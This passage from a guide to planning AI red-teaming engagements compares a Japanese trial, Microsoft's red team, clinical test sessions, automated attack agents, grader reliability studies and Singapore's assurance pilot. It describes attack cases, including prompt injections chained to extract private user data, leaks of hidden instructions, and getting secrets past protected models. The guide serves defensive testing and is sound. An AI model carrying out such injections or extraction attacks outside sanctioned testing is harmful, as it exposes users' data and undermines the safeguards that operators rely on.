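| Procedures | Number | Successful or possibly successful |
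|---|---:|---:|
| Prepared in advance | 61 | 4 |
| Modified during the test | 12 | 1 |
| Newly written during the test | 27 | 2 |
| **Total** | **100** | **7** |

The planner had prepared 70 procedures, and dropping R-5 removed nine. The seven successes exposed three weaknesses: the chatbot would follow injected instructions, it did not filter out confidential documents, and it might reveal its own hidden instructions. Only a newly written procedure found the last weakness, so a plan for a first engagement should reserve time for attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Changes and additions accounted for 39 of the 100 procedures in the trial. This is only a rough guide to how much time to reserve, because the institute does not report how long each procedure took.

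Nor is seven in a hundred an attack success rate. The figures count procedures, and a team can try one procedure many times. Repetition is necessary because a language model may refuse a request once and grant it the next time. If an attack works in a share p of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing it work at least once in n attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A single attempt will usually miss an attack that works one time in ten. Ten attempts give the team about a 65% chance of seeing it succeed at least once, and 29 attempts raise that to 95%. The institute tells teams to set the number of attempts and define success beforehand, but doesn't specify either. A buyer should have both written into the plan, because a report that an attack failed could otherwise be based on one attempt.

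Teams must also decide whether to stop at signs that an attack might work or continue until they have confirmed that it does. The trial's purpose was to find possible weaknesses, so the team did not always confirm them. For example, it listed the leak of hidden instructions as only possibly successful. A first-time buyer should ask for confirmation of any weakness that would be expensive to fix.

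During the attacks, the testers save the tools' logs, record their manual inputs, and take a screenshot of each success. They need these records to repeat the attacks after the repairs. When they finish, the test accounts must be deleted and any defences relaxed for the test must be restored, or the engagement will leave the system weaker than before.

### How far to rely on the scores

The scores look more precise than they are. Before the trial, malicious prompts (R-1) scored 3 for feasibility. After such attacks succeeded, the institute gave the resulting weakness a 1 for feasibility, which lowered the total from 6 to 4. The score for the misfiled document (R-6) also fell from 6 to 4, although the testers had just obtained the document. The chatbot's basic filters may explain part of the first change. The second is harder to justify, because the institute itself lists a direct leak of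 confidential information as an example of high impact.

A further problem is that adding the scores gives the same total to a disaster that only an expert could bring about (3 + 1) and a nuisance that anyone could cause (1 + 3). The institute presents the calculation as an example and lets organisations use their own. For a high-risk system, it would be sensible to give every scenario with an impact of 3 some testing time, whatever its total, unless the leader records why the scenario cannot apply.

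A good ranking also doesn't cover risks the team never set out to test. The trial did not check whether the chatbot's ordinary answers were true, even though the company needed strong protection against false information. R-2 covered only false data that someone had planted. A language model can also invent facts without being attacked, and the institute leaves employees to check for that when they use the answers. The institute does not claim that the trial had enough scenarios, or that the chatbot has no other weaknesses.

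The institute also lets teams decide how long to test, but tells them to consider the release date, the number and quality of the scenarios, and the time needed for repairs. The chart in its sample report spreads all fifteen steps, including planning and repairs, over four months and does not show the days of testing separately.

A buyer can still use the trial's figures to question a proposal. One tester would need ten working days to run a hundred procedures at ten a day, or 25 at four a day. Both speeds are assumptions, so the buyer should ask the tester for an estimate and the reasons behind it. If the list is too long for the time available, the lowest-ranked scenarios should be cut first. Improvised attacks produced two of the trial's seven successes, which is a reason to keep the time reserved for them even though it will look like the easiest thing to cut.

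## Hands-on testing: Microsoft's product team and sessions with clinicians

In the Japanese trial, the testers found one of the chatbot's three weaknesses only because they improvised new attacks. The attacks testers can improvise depend on what they know. Microsoft's AI red team knows how to attack software and has tested more than 100 products this way. Clinicians who tried out chatbots in group sessions drew on their knowledge of patients and found failures that a security team would probably have missed.

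### How Microsoft's team describes a failure

Microsoft set up the team in 2018 to look for ordinary security flaws and for inputs that fool predictive models. Generative AI greatly increased its workload, and by October 2024 the team had carried out over 80 operations covering more than 100 generative AI products, as Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) report in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*.

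The team describes each failure in five parts. The system is the whole model or application under test. The actor is the person the testers imitate, who may be a criminal or an ordinary user. The techniques are the testers' methods, recorded with the steps needed to repeat them. The weakness is the flaw that lets the techniques work, and the impact is the harm that follows.

Like the attack planner in the Japanese trial, Microsoft's testers start from the impact and work backwards. They also drop attacks that cannot work on the system they are testing. For example, a small model may not understand instructions disguised by encoding, so trying them would probably waste time.

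### An outdated component and a user in distress

Two of the five case studies that Bullwinkel and colleagues describe have almost nothing in common except this five-part form.

| Part | Video application | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| System | An application that processes video with generative AI | A chatbot built on a language model |
| Actor | An attacker | A person in distress |
| Techniques | Scan the application's services, then upload a specially made video file | Hold long conversations while playing the distressed person |
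| Weakness | An outdated component that lets outsiders send requests into the internal network | Inadequate safety training |
| Impact | Access to internal resources and higher privileges | Possible harm to the person's mental health |

The video application used an old version of FFmpeg, a common open-source video program. An attacker could upload a file that made the application's server request information from places outsiders cannot reach. This flaw, called server-side request forgery, was well known long before generative AI. The product's owners updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment without network access. The testers did not need to trick an AI model, so a team that only typed prompts would have missed the problem.

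In the chatbot case, the testers played ordinary users who had lost a loved one, wanted mental health advice or intended to harm themselves. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that harmful output is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident than when an attacker works to get it, and complain that most AI safety research assumes an attacker.

The hard part was deciding which replies counted as failures. The team was working with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines that would give testers the information they need to set up a scenario, examples of acceptable and risky replies, and the possible harms to the user, ranked by severity. The guidelines were unfinished in January 2025. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not report how often the chatbots replied badly.

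The two cases also need different evidence. One successful request into the internal network proves the security flaw, which engineers can then explain and repair. After one bad reply to a grieving user, the team still doesn't know how often it would happen again, what caused it, or whether another reader would call it harmful. A plan that covers both kinds of risk should therefore allow more time to repeat tests for harmful replies and judge the results.

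### Why the team built PyRIT

As Microsoft put generative AI into more products, its team could no longer test everything by hand. The team ran 80 operations between 2021 and October 2024, or about one every two and a half weeks. Testers also had more to try in each product, because newer models could handle images and sound or act through other software.

The team built PyRIT, an open-source Python framework. It includes collections of prompts, converters that rewrite prompts in other forms, automated attack strategies and automated graders. The tester sets the goal and chooses which parts to combine. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, PyRIT added automated support to what had been fully manual testing and helped the team find serious weaknesses faster. They publish no measured comparison of the two approaches.

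Even without Microsoft's volume problem, an organisation with one system needs to repeat its prompts, and PyRIT helps with that too. In another case study, the team checked an image generator for gender bias with prompts that mentioned, for example, a secretary and a boss without giving their sex. Because a single picture of a male boss would have proved little, the testers sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand.

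Software can handle that sort of repetition even in a small engagement, but someone has to connect it to the system first. If PyRIT lacks a suitable connection, that person must write the code for one.

### What Microsoft leaves to people

People on Microsoft's team choose which risks matter, define harms that no benchmark yet covers, and combine small weaknesses into a serious attack. In one operation, they used prompt injections to learn which internal functions an application had, then another injection to make it write a script that called those functions. Running the script let them extract users' private data. They wrote the injections by hand, and each step depended on understanding how the application's parts worked together.

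People also judge specialised output. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that language models were good at grading replies on simple questions, such as whether a reply contained hate speech, but were less reliable in fields like medicine and cybersecurity. These graders have probably improved since January 2025, but a buyer still cannot tell whether one is good enough without comparing its decisions with an expert's on a sample of outputs.

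Language and culture also complicate testing. The team tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. Although the final stage of training was only in English, the models' refusals carried over to the other three languages surprisingly well. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not assume that this would hold for languages with less training data, or that people everywhere would agree on what is harmful.

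Testers may spend days reading disturbing material, and Microsoft's team considers it important that they can step away and get mental health support. A small organisation should offer both before asking an employee to play a suicidal user.

### Borrowing experts, from Bing Chat to the 2026 alliance

Microsoft has long brought in people from outside its red team. *What is Red Teaming?*, a collection of case studies from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes the tests that came before Bing Chat, the search chatbot released in February 2023. After learning of OpenAI's GPT-4 in October 2022, Microsoft gathered more than 20 of its own specialists, including lawyers, engineers, and policy and security experts. They tested the model without any Microsoft protections and tried to find as many kinds of failure as possible. The group also gave a few national security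 specialists access to the model and interviewed them about what they saw.

Once Bing Chat had taken shape, more than 50 specialists tested the application with its protections in place. In weekly rounds, they examined the most important features and risks, wrote up the results, and passed them to the teams responsible for measurement and fixes. They found new risks beyond those listed from the first test.

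An organisation that builds on a bought model is in a similar position to the Bing Chat testers. It probably could not find 50 people, but the weekly schedule would also suit a much smaller group, because it gives the owner time to start fixing problems while testing continues.

In July 2026 Microsoft announced its External Red Team Alliance. The company explains in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* that many of the most serious failures require expertise in a particular field, language or region that no internal team can fully supply. Through the alliance, Microsoft has made gifts to 18 university laboratories on six continents and is building a network of specialists who can take part in its tests directly.

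Only the second part resembles hiring testers. The gifts carry no conditions, so the laboratories don't have to give Microsoft test results. Pistorius (2026) reports in *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* that the University of Washington received $25,000, and NYU (2026) reported a gift of the same size. Microsoft's announcement contains no findings from the network yet. It is still useful to a first-time buyer because in it one of the most experienced teams in the field admits that it lacks some of the knowledge it needs.

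### Three exercises in medicine

Clinicians have tested language models in a different way, by meeting for a session and trying the questions that they might ask at work.

*Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025) describes an event with 80 participants, including clinicians, students and technical professionals. Each table had at least one person with clinical expertise and one with computing expertise. The organisers supplied invented patient notes so that participants could ask complicated questions without first writing a case.

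*Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes a conference workshop held in August 2024. The 46 participants, 18 of whom had a clinical background, worked in 12 small groups. After a warm-up for people who had never used a chatbot, a clinician in each group described their daily work, and the group looked for places where a language model might help.

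In the third exercise, which was larger, the US Defense Department and Humane Intelligence, a technology non-profit, had clinicians and healthcare analysts test AI for two possible uses in military medicine, summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice. The volunteers used fictional cases, according to DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare* (2025).

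| | ChatGPT event | Conference workshop | Military exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 80 | 46 | Over 200 |
| Length of session | Not reported | About two hours | Not reported |
| Tested | Four versions of ChatGPT | Four models | Three unnamed models |
| Result | 376 prompts and 1,504 responses | 32 prompts that exposed failures | Over 800 possible weaknesses and biases |
| Failure rate | 20.1% | Not measured | Not reported |

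The military exercise produced the most findings but is the hardest to learn from. The department did not publish how many prompts participants tried, and it described the 800 findings only as potential problems. It said some involved demographic bias but gave no details.

The workshop did not produce a failure rate because groups recorded only bad answers. Forty-six people working for two hours produced 32 findings, or roughly one for every three person-hours, not counting preparation and analysis. When Balazadeh and colleagues tried the prompts again two to four months later, many of the failures did not recur, in some cases even on the model that had first produced them.

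Chang and colleagues counted 303 inappropriate responses. Of these, 156 contained factual errors or inventions, 101 were biased, 71 could have harmed a patient and 31 breached privacy; some fell into more than one group. The rate of inappropriate responses ranged from 16.5% for one version of GPT-4 to 25.8% for GPT-3.5. But at least one of the three later versions responded inappropriately to 81 (29%) of the 279 prompts that GPT-3.5 had handled acceptably. An organisation should therefore save its test prompts and run them again whenever the supplier changes the model.

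These models are now old, so their rates are a poor guide to current ones. The rates also don't reflect everyday use, because the organisers asked for difficult prompts. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* covers ordinary use of one system in 16 Kenyan clinics. Physicians reviewed 1,469 records and found invented or incorrect details in 3.4% and actively harmful recommendations in 7.8%. Sixty-seven of the harmful recommendations ended up in the final documentation, so a red team can't safely assume that professional users will catch the system's mistakes.

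The failure rate also depends on how failure is defined. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians reviewed answers from four chatbots and judged 21.6% to 43.2% problematic, depending on the chatbot, but only 5% to 13% unsafe.

### Which failures took a clinician to recognise

A tester without clinical training could have caught some of the errors. GPT-3.5 calculated a baby's due date by adding 280 days to 1 September and got 30 November, which is only 90 days later. GPT-4 drafted a letter telling a man that he had brain cancer, although the doctor had said he would leave the letter in the lobby of the patient's office.

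Other answers contained errors that a security tester without medical training could have missed. One version of GPT-4 ruled out a type of heart attack in a woman with chest pain because her heart tracing did not show the usual sign. A reviewer pointed out that the sign can take hours to appear. In another case, the model wrote that a patient was receiving nothing to prevent blood clots, but the patient's notes included "SCDs", an abbreviation for compression devices that help prevent them.

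In the workshop, a group asked GPT-4o to act as a joint-replacement surgeon and advise a woman with severe knee pain. It recommended a knee replacement, but her symptoms, which included pain shooting down the back of her leg, suggested other conditions that the operation would not treat. The model probably recommended the operation because of the speciality it was given.

Clinical knowledge also helped people think of what to ask. One participant gave GPT-4o the same X-ray twice, labelled as before and after spinal surgery, and the model described how much straighter the spine had become. Anyone who knew the images were identical could see that the answer was wrong, but it took someone familiar with clinical work to think that a surgeon might ask for such a comparison.

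Testers could detect some bias only by comparing answers. Chang and colleagues report that when participants changed only a patient's race, a model's plan after a fall included pain relief for a white patient but not for a Black patient. The haulage company could test its CV-screening assistant the same way, with pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's name.

Technical participants also explained how to phrase prompts to test the models' limits. Phrasing made a large difference. A model would say that it was not acceptable to leave private health information in a public place, but when asked to draft a letter for that purpose, it did so without a warning. Testers who only ask a system about its rules may therefore miss cases where it breaks them.

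Field expertise is not always necessary. A security professional won an earlier Defense Department competition to find bias in a language model. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) lists among his findings discrimination against pregnant women and the model's tendency to assume that senior officers were men. Many people could recognise those failures. An organisation should book its experts for failures that far fewer people could recognise, such as the missed compression devices.

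### What the clinical sessions left untested

At both the ChatGPT event and the conference workshop, participants typed questions into general-purpose models that had no connection to patient records, staff accounts or prescribing software. Neither event tested a hospital's own system, so the results don't show whether one patient's file could leak to another patient, whether a referral letter could carry a prompt injection, or whether an old software component could let an intruder in.

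The organisers also ruled out some attacks. Chang and colleagues told participants not to insert hostile commands that would never occur in medical care, and Balazadeh and colleagues assumed that users meant well. Those choices were reasonable for studying honest mistakes by doctors, but a buyer who commissioned only this kind of session would learn very little about attackers.

Clinicians could learn some of the missing skills. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic worked with biosecurity experts to find out whether its models could help someone cause biological harm. According to Frontier Model Forum, the company taught the experts how to get past the models' safety rules. Doctors and recruiters have time to learn how to attack a model through a chat window but not how to find flaws in a server, so a security tester should do the server work.

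### The skills one system needs

There is no standard red team to copy. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. They found time limits ranging from thirty minutes to two weeks, and testers ranging from lay people to licensed professionals. Still, the cases above suggest a fairly short list of skills for testing a system built on a language model.

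| Skill | Why the team needs it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking AI applications | To carry out prompt injections and long conversations, and combine weaknesses | Full-time during testing |
| Ordinary software security | To find outdated components, weak accounts and unsafe connections | Part-time, or the same person |
| Programming | To connect tools, repeat attempts and keep logs | Part-time, or the same person |
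| Knowledge of the field | To suggest realistic cases, define harm and judge outputs | Part-time |
| Knowledge of the system | To prepare the test copy, supply logs and explain odd behaviour | Part-time, but available every day |
| Users' languages and cultures | To notice failures that the other testers would misread | Part-time, where users differ from the team |

Three people could cover most of this for the CV-screening assistant: a security tester who can also program, a recruiter, and the engineer who maintains the assistant. If no tester has all three technical skills, the company needs two testers. The tester should work full-time because each attack depends on what the last one revealed, and switching between testing and other jobs would make the tester lose track.

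A recruiter can catch errors that a tester might miss. For example, a tester might accept a low rating for an applicant with a Polish driving licence, while a recruiter who hires drivers would know that the licence is valid throughout the EU. But the company does not need the recruiter every day. Participants in the workshop found the 32 failures in about two hours, and Anthropic spent just over 150 hours with its biosecurity experts over six months, or about six hours a week for the whole group.

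Judging the results may take longer than producing them. Chang and colleagues had two medical students review each response and a third settle disagreements, and they warn that inappropriate answers were often subtle and slow to verify. Their 1,504 responses required at least 3,008 readings, or about 150 hours if each took three minutes.

In a first engagement, the team can keep this manageable by sending the experts only the outputs that the tester cannot judge. If two recruiters each spend five minutes on each of 60 such outputs, the review takes each of them five hours. Half a day of planning and two two-hour sessions would bring each recruiter's total to about 13 hours. Including the second recruiter adds only those 13 hours and would show where the company's own experts disagree about what a fair rating is.

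Experts can also help after the sessions end by writing cases that software then varies. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*. In the 2025 preprint, three licensed clinicians wrote 111 scenarios for the bias tests, and the researchers then changed details such as the patient's identity or the tone of the message. The haulage company's recruiters could write a dozen invented applications in their planning time, and the tester could reuse them throughout the engagement.

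## Automated testing: an agent-run assessment and an experiment on instructions

Software could turn the recruiters' dozen invented applications into thousands of test inputs overnight. Someone would then have the harder job of deciding which replies were failures.

### How an automated test runs

The tester starts with a goal in ordinary words, such as getting the CV-screening assistant to give a top rating to a driver who has no licence. A program, usually built on a language model, writes a first input and sends it to the system. An automated grader scores the reply against the goal. The program uses the reply and the score to write a better input, and repeats this until it succeeds or runs out of tries. It logs every input, reply and score so that a person can check and repeat the tests.

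The program may also rewrite an input, for example in another language, because a model can refuse a request in one form but comply with it in another. The same loop works on a predictive model if the program makes small changes to the input numbers or images and the grader checks whether the model's answer has changed.

With most tools, a tester has to choose the attack methods and write code to combine them. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) describe an agent that their company, Dreadnode, built to do this work. The tester types a goal, and the agent chooses from over 45 attack methods, 450 ways to rewrite an input and 130 graders. It then writes a script, runs it and drafts the findings.

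### Three hours with Llama Scout

Dreadnode's team tested the agent on Llama Scout, a language model that Meta released in 2025, using 68 goals from existing sets on harmful content and bias. The agent ran 674 attacks, each a series of tries at one goal, totaling 7,727 tries. The same language model wrote the attacks and graded the replies. The run took about three hours, and nobody wrote any code. Dheekonda and colleagues report a success rate of about 85%.

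Their own breakdown of the results gives a lower figure:

| Outcome | Attacks | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full success | 401 | 59.5% |
| Partial success | 20 | 3.0% |
| Refusal | 253 | 37.5% |

The 85% is 573 findings divided by 674 attacks. Since only 421 attacks succeeded fully or partly, at least 152 of the findings must be refusals. Exactly 152 findings are rated "low" in severity, which covers scores from 0.3 up to 0.5 out of 1. The platform therefore probably counts a reply as a finding once it scores 0.3, even when it also labels the reply a refusal. Dheekonda and colleagues don't explain why there are more findings than successes. They also give success rates of 96% to 100% for each of the three attack methods, which cannot average 85%. Those rates may count goals reached rather than attacks.

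Even 59.5% means Llama Scout was easy to attack. But the agent tested the model alone, so the result is weak evidence about an application with its own instructions, filters and documents. In one finding, the model used gendered language in a job description for a software engineer. An employer would want to know this, but it doesn't show whether a screening tool built on the model would rate women lower.

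### Which tasks got shorter

Dheekonda and colleagues claim that their agent cuts red teaming from weeks to hours. The three hours covered choosing methods, writing and running scripts, scoring replies, and sorting the findings by severity and by the categories in published standards. The agent probably saved time on these tasks, especially for a tester who would otherwise have to learn a toolkit such as PyRIT. However, nobody carried out the same assessment by hand, so the "weeks" are an estimate. The team also acknowledge that they did not compare the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's. They add that a full engagement takes days, and base this on unpublished internal work.

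The trial left out several slow tasks. The goals already existed, and the model was available through a hosted service, so the team did not have to build a test copy or connect an application. It also did not have to agree on repairs with a system owner. The operator reviewed results during the run but could hardly have read all 573 findings carefully in that time. At five minutes each, reading them would take almost 48 hours, or 16 times as long as the run.

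All three authors work for Dreadnode, and testers need access to its platform to use the agent. A buyer who hears a similar claim from a supplier should ask for a trial on the buyer's own system, timed from the first planning meeting until a person has checked the last finding.

### Scripts and people on the same challenges

In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, another team at Dreadnode (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) had already compared automated and manual attacks, using 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, the company's free practice site. The site's 30 language-model challenges included extracting a secret from a protected model and making a model misuse a tool. Users solved a challenge 69.5% of the time when they automated at least part of their work on it, compared with 47.6% when they worked only by hand.

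Persistence probably explains much of the gap. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual sessions averaged eight. If an attack works once in 200 independent tries, eight tries have a 4% chance of revealing it and 472 tries have a 91% chance. In one session, a script failed 613 times before it extracted protected data from a database, and few people would have kept trying that long.

Users chose their own methods, so the comparison was not a controlled experiment. Those who wrote scripts could program and may also have been more skilled or more determined. Mulla and colleagues had to infer who had used a script, partly from the number and timing of requests. Most of the challenges also ran on models that are now old, such as GPT-3.5.

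People working by hand had the higher success rate on five of the 30 challenges:

| Challenge | By hand | With automation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Get information from a protected database | 41% | 25% |
| Extract knowledge that the model protects | 33% | 27% |
| Get a secret out despite a limit on reply length (second version) | 57% | 50% |
| Get a secret out despite a limit on reply length (third version) | 9% | 0% |
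| Extract a secret from the model's hidden instructions (third version) | 51% | 50% |

These leads may be due to chance, since only about four people automated their work on the database challenge. Successful manual attackers were also faster, with a median of 1.5 minutes against 11.6 for automated ones. But a user who can solve a challenge in two minutes has no reason to write a script, so attackers used scripts disproportionately on the harder challenges. The speed figures are inconsistent. Mulla and colleagues say that manual attackers were 5.2 times faster, but their medians imply almost eight times. They also give a manual solving time for a challenge that nobody solved by hand, according to their results.

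Unlike most real tests, each Crucible challenge had a hidden code that proved success, so a script could confirm with certainty that an attack had worked. An unfair rating contains no such code, so a program that searches for unfair ratings needs a grader that can make mistakes.

### When the grader is wrong

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compares eight graders on the same 1,040 replies from two Llama models. People judged that the attacks had succeeded in 4.2% of replies from one model and 5.0% from the other. The graders' rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. For one grader that scored replies from 1 to 5, the measured attack success rate fell from 4.6% to 1.3% when the minimum score for success was raised from 3 to 5.

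A grader can get the success rate roughly right while misidentifying most of the successes. OpenAI's moderation tool missed 35 of the 48 real successes and wrongly flagged 45 other replies. It therefore counted 58 successes, or 5.6% of replies, when the true rate was 4.6%. Only 13 of the 58 were real, so a list of findings based on that tool would have been nearly useless.

The choice of grader can even reverse the ranking of two models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack that, under a rule-based grader, succeeded 24% of the time on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Under a grader built on ChatGPT, the rates were 64% and 36%.

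The errors also don't run in the same direction in every study. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), which tested attacks on agents, checked equal numbers of graded successes and failures. Every error it found was a false success, where the grader had counted an attack although its intended effect never happened. In one check, the grader and the reviewers agreed on 94% of cases. All the disagreements were over graded successes, which made up half the cases, so about 12% of those successes were false.

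In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), by contrast, the grader mostly erred by missing harmful replies. Experts checked 270 replies and found 26 harmful ones that the grader had missed and 10 harmless ones that it had wrongly flagged. Correcting these errors adds 16 harmful replies to the grader's count and raises the failure rate by about six percentage points.

To correct a reported rate, a person can check one random sample of outputs that the grader called failures and another of outputs it passed. The corrected rate is

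$$\hat{\alpha}=q\,c+(1-q)\,m$$

where q is the grader's failure rate, c is the share of checked "failures" that the person confirms, and m is the share of checked "passes" that were really failures.

Suppose a grader flags 100 of 1,000 outputs from the CV-screening assistant. A recruiter checks 50 of the flagged outputs and confirms 40, then checks 100 of the passes and finds three failures. The corrected failure rate is 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.03, or 10.7%. This is close to the grader's 10%, but about 20 of the flagged outputs are harmless and the grader probably missed about 27 failures. The estimate is still rough, because three failures in a sample of 100 are consistent with a true failure rate among the passes of about 0.6% to 8.5%. That uncertainty alone would put the corrected rate between roughly 9% and 16%.

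The correction also depends on who does the checking. In *Anecdoctoring* (2025), a study of automated attacks in several languages and places, four of the researchers checked 200 grades using the grader's own criteria. On the Indian sample, one reviewer agreed with the grader every time, while the other scored much more cautiously. Lowering the cutoff from 4 to 3 removed almost all the disagreement. Two reviewers should therefore grade some of the same outputs and agree on a cutoff before dividing the rest.

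### When only the instructions changed

People also shape an automated test through the instructions they write for it. Feffer and colleagues studied this effect after reviewing 228 exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. The instructions in the review ranged from a single line to several hundred words, and some did not define what counted as harm.

For their experiment, Feffer and colleagues took instructions from five real exercises run by people. A language model rewrote each one for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail, producing 45 sets of instructions. The least detailed versions named only the kind of harm, and the most detailed named one specific example. The same model then turned each set into 100 attacks on each of five target models, 22,500 in all. The researchers used the same attack method and grader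 throughout, and 20,812 of the results were usable.

| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Detail about the harm | Low 18.3%, medium 16.1%, high 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

The effect of detail depended on the type of harm. For physical harm, the success rate fell from 14.6% to 12.5% as the instructions became more specific, perhaps because naming a severe harm made some models refuse. For psychological harm, the most specific instructions succeeded most often, at 22.7%. Short instructions did better than long ones once Feffer and colleagues adjusted for the other differences, so the ranking by length is also less clear than it looks. They found the same main patterns when they used a more advanced model as the attacker and as a target.

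The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker than one might expect from 20,812 results. Feffer and colleagues varied the harm and the level of detail themselves, but whether a set of instructions had examples or definitions depended on which of the five original texts it came from. Those texts also differed in other ways, any of which could have caused the gap. One automated grader judged all the results, and the researchers accept that another grader might have given very different rates.

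The experiment had no human testers, so it is even less clear how people would respond to the same instructions. Feffer and colleagues suggest that definitions may have lowered the success rate by triggering refusals, but a recruiter would not refuse to test for discrimination just because the instructions defined it. People can also ask what an instruction means, draw on cases from their own work, or get bored and stop. The researchers say that simulations are no substitute for studies of human testers.

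An organisation should therefore keep its definitions of harm, even though they were associated with lower success rates in the simulation. Without them, testers and the system owner will probably argue about what the results mean. The finding most applicable to a first engagement is that wording can change the results, so two success rates are not comparable if the testers worked from different instructions.

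### What to automate in a first engagement

The best tasks to automate first are those where a program can recognise failure without a language-model grader. For the CV-screening assistant, a script can submit the paired applications with different names and compare the ratings. It can also put a unique phrase in one invented applicant's file and search for it in every other applicant's summary. Finding the phrase there proves, as clearly as a code does on Crucible, that the assistant has leaked information between files.

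Scripts are also useful for repeating an attack a tester found by hand, trying small variations on it, and rerunning saved tests. They can run an opening round of known attacks, as in the Japanese trial.

People should choose the harms, define failure, follow up odd behaviour and confirm every finding. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) likewise argues that automation should complement human judgement, partly because the field has no standard way to measure success. People who review automated results can still be exposed to disturbing material. Feffer and colleagues had to read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm when they reviewed a selection of theirs.

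The size of an automated run should depend on how much people can read. If two recruiters have time to judge 60 outputs, a run that flags 573 will leave most of them unchecked. The tester should start with a few goals, see how many outputs need a recruiter's judgement, and only then add more goals. Running two different graders can help the recruiters decide which outputs to read. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, the eight graders disagreed on 112 of the 1,040 replies, but those contained 39 of the 48 real successes. The recruiters should still check a few outputs on which the graders agree, since both graders can make the same mistake.

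### What the written brief should contain

The brief is the document that tells testers what to attempt and how to judge the result. Feffer and colleagues list thirteen ways in which such instructions vary, and most of them are things an organisation should settle before testing starts. A brief for the CV-screening assistant might cover:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Objective | Find ways for applicants to manipulate ratings, and cases where the assistant rates people unfairly |
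| Target and access | The named version on the test copy, through the application form and the recruiter's screen |
| Scenarios | One broad (any unfair rejection) and several specific (hidden text in a CV raises its rating) |
| Examples | Two invented cases for each specific scenario |
| Definition of failure | The rating changes by at least one band when only the applicant's name changes |
| Limits | Permitted methods and hours, maximum requests per hour, and when to stop |
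| People | Who tests, who judges the outputs, and who settles disagreements |
| Grading | The grader and its cutoff, and how many flagged and passed outputs a person will check |
| Records | Every input, output, time and software version, with the number of attempts |
| Time and payment | Testing days, and a fixed fee |

The brief needs both broad and specific scenarios because testers who receive only a specific list may not look beyond it. It should also include a request to report anything worrying outside the definitions, marked separately so that it does not change the failure rate. A fixed fee is safer than payment per finding, which would reward testers for splitting one weakness into several findings.

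If an agent does some of the testing, it needs the same objective, limits and definitions, plus exact formats for its inputs and outputs. The tester should save both versions of the instructions and date any changes made during the engagement. If someone adds examples on the third day and the success rate then rises, the company will need those dates to see that the new instructions may have caused the rise.

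## Inside or outside testers: Singapore's assurance pilot

The haulage company now has a brief but nobody to carry it out. Its recruiters can judge ratings and its engineer knows how the CV-screening assistant works, but none of them has attacked an AI system. The company could train them, hire a firm, or do both. A pilot in Singapore gives a good idea of what outside testers need from the organisation that hires them.

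### How the pilot worked

The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025 and published the lessons in May. According to its *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), the pilot matched 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. They came from nine jurisdictions, and the applications covered ten industries, including banking, healthcare and technology. All but one of the applications were already in use, though seven of those were in beta or open only to selected users.

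The rules required an outside party to test the whole application, so the pilot has no case tested only by in-house staff for comparison. The foundation did not ask to see the test results, so the published accounts describe in detail how the firms worked but contain little about what failed.

Many pairings took 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, and a few took hundreds. The teams spent so long deciding what to test and how that most firms had time for only a few hundred test cases. In 13 of the 17 cases, they struggled to find or create suitable test data. Five had trouble with the interface between the testers' software and the application, and five with confidentiality, privacy or security restrictions.

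The foundation's four lessons were to test the risks that matter for the particular application, expect to create test data, check the steps inside the application as well as its final output, and compare automated graders with human judgement. The foundation added that organisations underestimate how much of their experts' time testing takes.

### A hospital's summaries of medical reports

Changi General Hospital has an application that reads reports on colonoscopies and tissue samples, then drafts a summary with a recommendation for monitoring the patient. The AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) describes how SoftServe, a consulting company, tested it. The hospital asked what could hurt a patient, and chose two risks on that basis, a wrong fact in the summary and a recommendation that departed from the medical guidelines. It also doubted whether the automated score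 it had been using to judge the summaries was reliable.

SoftServe worked with about 100 anonymised reports in a secure staging environment. The hospital's experts had prepared the correct answers. Scripts compared eight facts from each summary, such as the number of polyps, with those answers, and then compared the recommendations. Some recommendations were right even though the application had got a fact wrong, so testing only the recommendations would have missed those errors.

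The two teams needed only about 30 hours. Their main difficulty was getting enough time from clinicians, who had to decide what a good summary was for unusual cases and check each improvement. The hospital also changed the application's instructions slightly so that the scripts could read its output. Even a small change can affect a language model's answers, so a buyer who allows one should rerun some cases on the unchanged version.

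A sample of 100 is also small. Even if every summary had passed, the true error rate could have been as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. SoftServe suggested that measuring real-world accuracy might take 1,000 examples.

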